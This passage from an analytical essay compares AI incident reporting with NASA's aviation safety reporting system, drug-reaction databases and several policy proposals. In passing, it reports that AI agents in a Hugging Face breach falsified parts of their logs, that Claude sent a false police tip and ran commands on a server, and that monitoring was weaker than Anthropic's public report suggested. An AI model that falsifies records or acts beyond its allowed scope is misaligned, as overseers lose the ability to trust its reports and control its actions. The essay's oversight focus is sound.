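British annual reports show a similar gap between the AI risks companies mention and the harms they disclose. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only seven of all the reports disclosed any harm from AI. Most of these companies may have had no incident to disclose, so the low count is weaker evidence of underreporting than the American figures, which start from known incidents.

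Companies can fairly reply that these documents are for investors, and that a false tip in a spam folder would not change the value of a large company. Allmendinger and colleagues criticise this standard because harm to other people enters the filings only if it may cost the company money. Anthropic, which applied in autumn 2026 to sell shares to the public, will face the same test. That test would not require it to mention the Philadelphia police, so its voluntary reports will remain the more useful record.

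### Examples withheld from the public

A company that reports voluntarily also decides what to leave out. In October 2026, METR, one of the two groups that studied the Hugging Face breach, reviewed a different Anthropic document, its risk report. In that report, Anthropic judged that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and wrote in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

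METR still thought the risk was probably low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, and it did show them to an outside group that was free to criticise it. But even a careful reader of the published version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and better terminology could not have prevented that.

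The report on unintended actions also omits some details to protect the organisations involved. This matters little for the police tip, because the police have described it themselves. But readers have only Anthropic's word that the commands Claude ran on the server had minimal impact.

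## Reporting systems run by someone other than the maker

A pilot in the United States who makes a dangerous mistake can report it confidentially to NASA, which doesn't employ or license airline pilots. NASA removes the names, codes the event and warns whoever can fix the problem. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI. Developers such as Anthropic find and label many of their own models' failures. Several groups have proposed outside reporting or investigation for AI, and most of the proposals draw on aviation or medicine.

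### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. They reported it through United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn other airlines. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper arguing for confidential reporting, describes these events as the origin of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

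In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national programme for reporting safety problems. It soon recognised that pilots would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which has no enforcement role, to receive the reports. NASA began receiving them in April 1976. The FAA provides most of the money, and a committee from across the aviation industry advises NASA on how to run the system.

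Airlines also run their own programmes, and NASA's paper gives three reasons not to rely on them alone. Fear of liability can distort an internal investigation, a company may suppress information that makes it look bad, and other companies may never learn about the problem. NASA was arguing for its own system, but the United warning is a real example of the third problem.

### One report, step by step

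Suppose a pilot at Los Angeles nearly taxis onto closed pavement because the painted X that marks it is hard to see in the rain. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) together explain what happens next:

1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and give it a rough category. They pass reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the names still attached.
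3. If the hazard needs attention, analysts remove identifying details and send an alert to an organisation that can deal with it.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. They code these using NASA's own taxonomy, and may telephone the pilot to clear up anything uncertain.
5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report and keeps no copy.
6. After a final check of the coding, the record goes into a public database, including the pilot's account without identifying details. NASA destroys the original.

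The alert in this example is real. In 2023 the airport replied that it would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway.

The telephone call, or *callback*, helps NASA analysts with the kind of coding problems that occur in medicine. A medical coder with one line of text about a cut wrist has to guess whether the patient meant to die, whereas a NASA analyst can ask what the pilot meant. Many of the analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. But they can ask only until NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter. Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

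Protecting identities can also remove useful information. Until 1995, NASA deleted the make and model of the aircraft, which would have made it hard to find a fault common to one type.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

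- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have known about it.

The returned strip lets the pilot prove the last of these without NASA having to keep a name.

### Two million reports and no rates

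ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now usually gets more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, and mechanics sent about 3%. NASA's figures work out to roughly one alert for every 600 reports from 2014 to 2023.

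These numbers cannot show how often anything goes wrong. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that does not mean each flight became 39% safer. Dividing by the number of flights would not fix this, because people report only some events and the share they report may change. Pilots may also report broken rules more readily than other hazards because doing so offers protection from penalties. The FAA advises against using the reports for trends in general, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

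NASA does not verify the reports submitted to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots can badly misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence.

NASA also cannot make anyone act on an alert. Billings reported that in the first quarter of operation in 1976, it sent 130 alerts and received 108 replies, and action was under way on 70 of them. That is a fairly good result given that no one was required to act. ASRS has also influenced aviation's vocabulary. NASA says the system helped change the term "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which makes it clearer that this pilot has a job to do.

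Some warnings sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had too little effect. In *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades*, Christie (2025) found at least 15 ASRS reports since 1991 of planes and helicopters flying dangerously close together near the Arlington, Virginia, airport. In 2015, a regional jet that had switched from runway 1 to runway 33 nearly hit a helicopter about 400 feet above the ground. On 29 January 2025, another jet accepted the same switch and collided with an army helicopter, killing 67 people.

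Christie searched after the crash, when it was obvious what to look for, and 15 reports in more than 30 years are easy to overlook among two million. Still, the NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the FAA could have used data from a voluntary reporting system "any time", according to FlightGlobal. Having NASA collect reports makes pilots more willing to send them, but the FAA still has to read them and respond.

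### Drug reports and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre

Patients and doctors in the United States can report a drug's suspected side effects directly to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. Many instead tell the manufacturer, which passes the case on to the FDA. As with medical devices, the great majority of drug reports reach the FDA through companies.

A manufacturer assigns the terms for cases it forwards to the FDA, while the FDA arranges the coding of cases it receives directly. A regulator could check for bias by comparing the terms chosen for similar descriptions in the two groups. Direct reports are not necessarily better, though, since a patient may leave out details that a company's safety staff would have asked for.

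The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an independent foundation in Sweden, is further removed from the manufacturers. It runs VigiBase, the WHO's global database of suspected drug reactions, which combines reports from national drug-safety centres. Its staff look for signals that a single country might have too few cases to notice. They share these signals with the national centres but, like NASA, cannot order anyone to act.

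The centre analyses reports independently, but a manufacturer may have coded a case long before it reaches Uppsala. If a company files suicidal events under a milder term, the centre can miss them in its statistics, just as the FDA can. Having more analysts study the coded records would not fix this unless someone went back to the original descriptions.

### Proposals for AI

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, railways and pesticides. Eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. Wei and Heim think databases like the AI Incident Database are a good start but often lack the information people need to prevent a repeat, partly because industry and government participate little in them.

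They also find that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability well. Engineers won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them or their employer, while a system that never punishes anyone does little for the victims. One option is to run two systems: a voluntary one for learning, like aviation's, and one where the public can report harm and prompt an audit.

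Having several channels also yields more information. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports in the database, but they added information to another 7% that others had filed.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a government system with mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. They worry that a broad duty to report would produce too many poor reports. Their system needs a capable agency, which they acknowledge is hard to provide. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

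GovAI focuses on what happens after an incident is reported. Its September 2026 brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source, and checks that developers have made the repairs they promised. Current AI reporting laws leave much of this out. For example, OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation.

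Incident reporting works best when the developer can see the failure. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computer, so its developer may never learn what it did. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, use this example to argue that reports should come from everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that adapt and deploy models. Their memo, a response to New York's RAISE Act, also says the law should consider how autonomously a system acts, which tools it has and where people use it, as well as how much computing power went into training it.

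Matias and Zhang also ask for common reporting standards, easier ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest. An investigator who is independent of the developer can still have a conflict if they sell a competing product or hope to win the developer as a client.

Users could also report directly. CSET found only two organisations actively collecting AI reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs, which it treated as separate from other voluntary reports. A chatbot user is often better placed to report than an airline passenger, because the user can attach the whole conversation, while the passenger sees almost nothing of the cockpit. But the user usually can't see the developer's instructions to the chatbot, or whether the same thing is happening to other people.

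The number of users could be a bigger difficulty. Meta's agent system, Muse, passed four million users within weeks of its launch in September 2026. If one user in a thousand filed a report each month, Muse alone would generate 4,000 reports, nearly half the number NASA received from all of aviation in February. Software would have to do most of the first reading of these reports.

The table shows who would do each of the four tasks. Some entries for the AI proposals are inferences, because the proposals organise the work differently.

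| System or proposal | Writes the terms | Assigns them | Holds the records | Investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | NASA's analysts | NASA, without names | Other authorities, if they choose; the NTSB for accidents |
| Wei and Heim's two-system option | Whoever runs each system | Whoever runs each system | Kept separately by each system | A regulator, after public reports |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Government | Reporters, then an agency | An agency | Agencies with existing powers |
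| GovAI | Lawmakers | Developers at first | Developers, under preservation rules | Independent investigators, for serious cases |
| Matias and Zhang | A standards process | Reporters across the supply chain | The state | Investigators who disclose conflicts of interest |
| Direct user reports | An outside body | The same body | The same body, except for the developer's logs | That body or a regulator |

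### Logs and expertise

Under every one of the AI proposals, a developer or deployer would still be the first to hold some of the best evidence. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Public databases usually lack sensitive material such as the model's written reasoning. Developers also understand their own systems better than anyone else, so they can reasonably ask what an outsider would add.

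In aviation, operators have to keep the evidence and someone else examines it. Before the crash at Reagan National, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to runway 33. The cockpit recorder showed that the crew never received that word, according to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. The controller had no way of knowing about either problem and the crew were dead, so none of them could have reported what happened, but investigators found both problems from the recording.

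Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers and deployers keep specified information and give it to investigators on request. AI logs need more protection than cockpit recordings, since the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified parts of their logs. The logs should be stored where the agent can't change them. The same case suggests that outsiders can have enough expertise to investigate, because METR and Redwood Research found the falsified logs.

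### Context

An outsider who classifies incidents can misread an event that an insider would understand. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around it doesn't show it every error message. Someone who saw only the result would probably blame the model.

This is a good reason to allow callbacks and hire people who know the trade, as NASA does, but a weaker reason to leave coding to the developer. The blinded experts who used C-CASA agreed with one another more closely than with the drug companies, although they relied on narratives the companies had written. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for AI. It would be fairly simple to give a hundred incident logs to both developers' staff and outside coders, then compare their labels and the reasons for any disagreement.

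Reports should also include the agent's instructions and the limits on what it could do. Without them, neither an insider nor an outsider can tell whether Anthropic's false police tip was a "control incident".

### Secrecy

Publishing an incident can show attackers how to repeat it, but a developer can report a flaw to an outside body without making it public. NASA similarly sends its alerts first to organisations that can fix the hazard.

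In October 2026 the FAA went further for a separate programme, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, in which government and industry share safety data. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) explains that information submitted voluntarily will generally be exempt from freedom of information requests. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, intentional falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA may still release information with the identities removed. The agency argued that participants might otherwise withhold information. That is plausible, but the protection can last indefinitely, which is much longer than most security flaws need to stay confidential.

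Removing names from reports would also work less well for AI than for aviation. Many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies build frontier models, and readers would know that an anonymous account of agents breaking into Hugging Face was about OpenAI. For a security flaw, delaying publication would be more useful than anonymity. The outside body could immediately warn other developers in private and publish the full account after the flaw is fixed.

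### Punishment

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is usually cited as evidence that people report more when they don't fear punishment. Its monthly intake has grown about 25-fold, and the FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Other changes may explain part of the growth, since flying has increased, online forms have made reporting easier, and airlines can now send NASA copies of their internal reports. ASRS does show that a confidential system can keep people's trust for 50 years.

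Even the threat of punishment does not ensure timely reporting. Manufacturers are legally required to report device failures, yet about 600,000 reports were late in a little over three years. A mandatory system therefore needs someone to check for missing reports, while people need a reason to take part in a voluntary one.

The aviation rules mainly protect individuals, whereas GovAI's "safe harbor" would protect developers. One mistake can end a pilot's career, while a large developer can easily afford California's maximum fine, though lawsuits may cost it far more. The case for protecting an engineer who reports a problem is therefore stronger than the case for protecting the company.

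Aviation also withholds the protection after an accident. A similar rule for AI would protect an engineer who reported that an agent almost escaped from a test, but not a company whose agent broke into someone else's systems. The engineer's employer might still guess who sent the report, since only a few people may know about a particular test. If the hazard allowed a delay, an outside body could reduce that risk by waiting for similar reports from several companies and describing them together.
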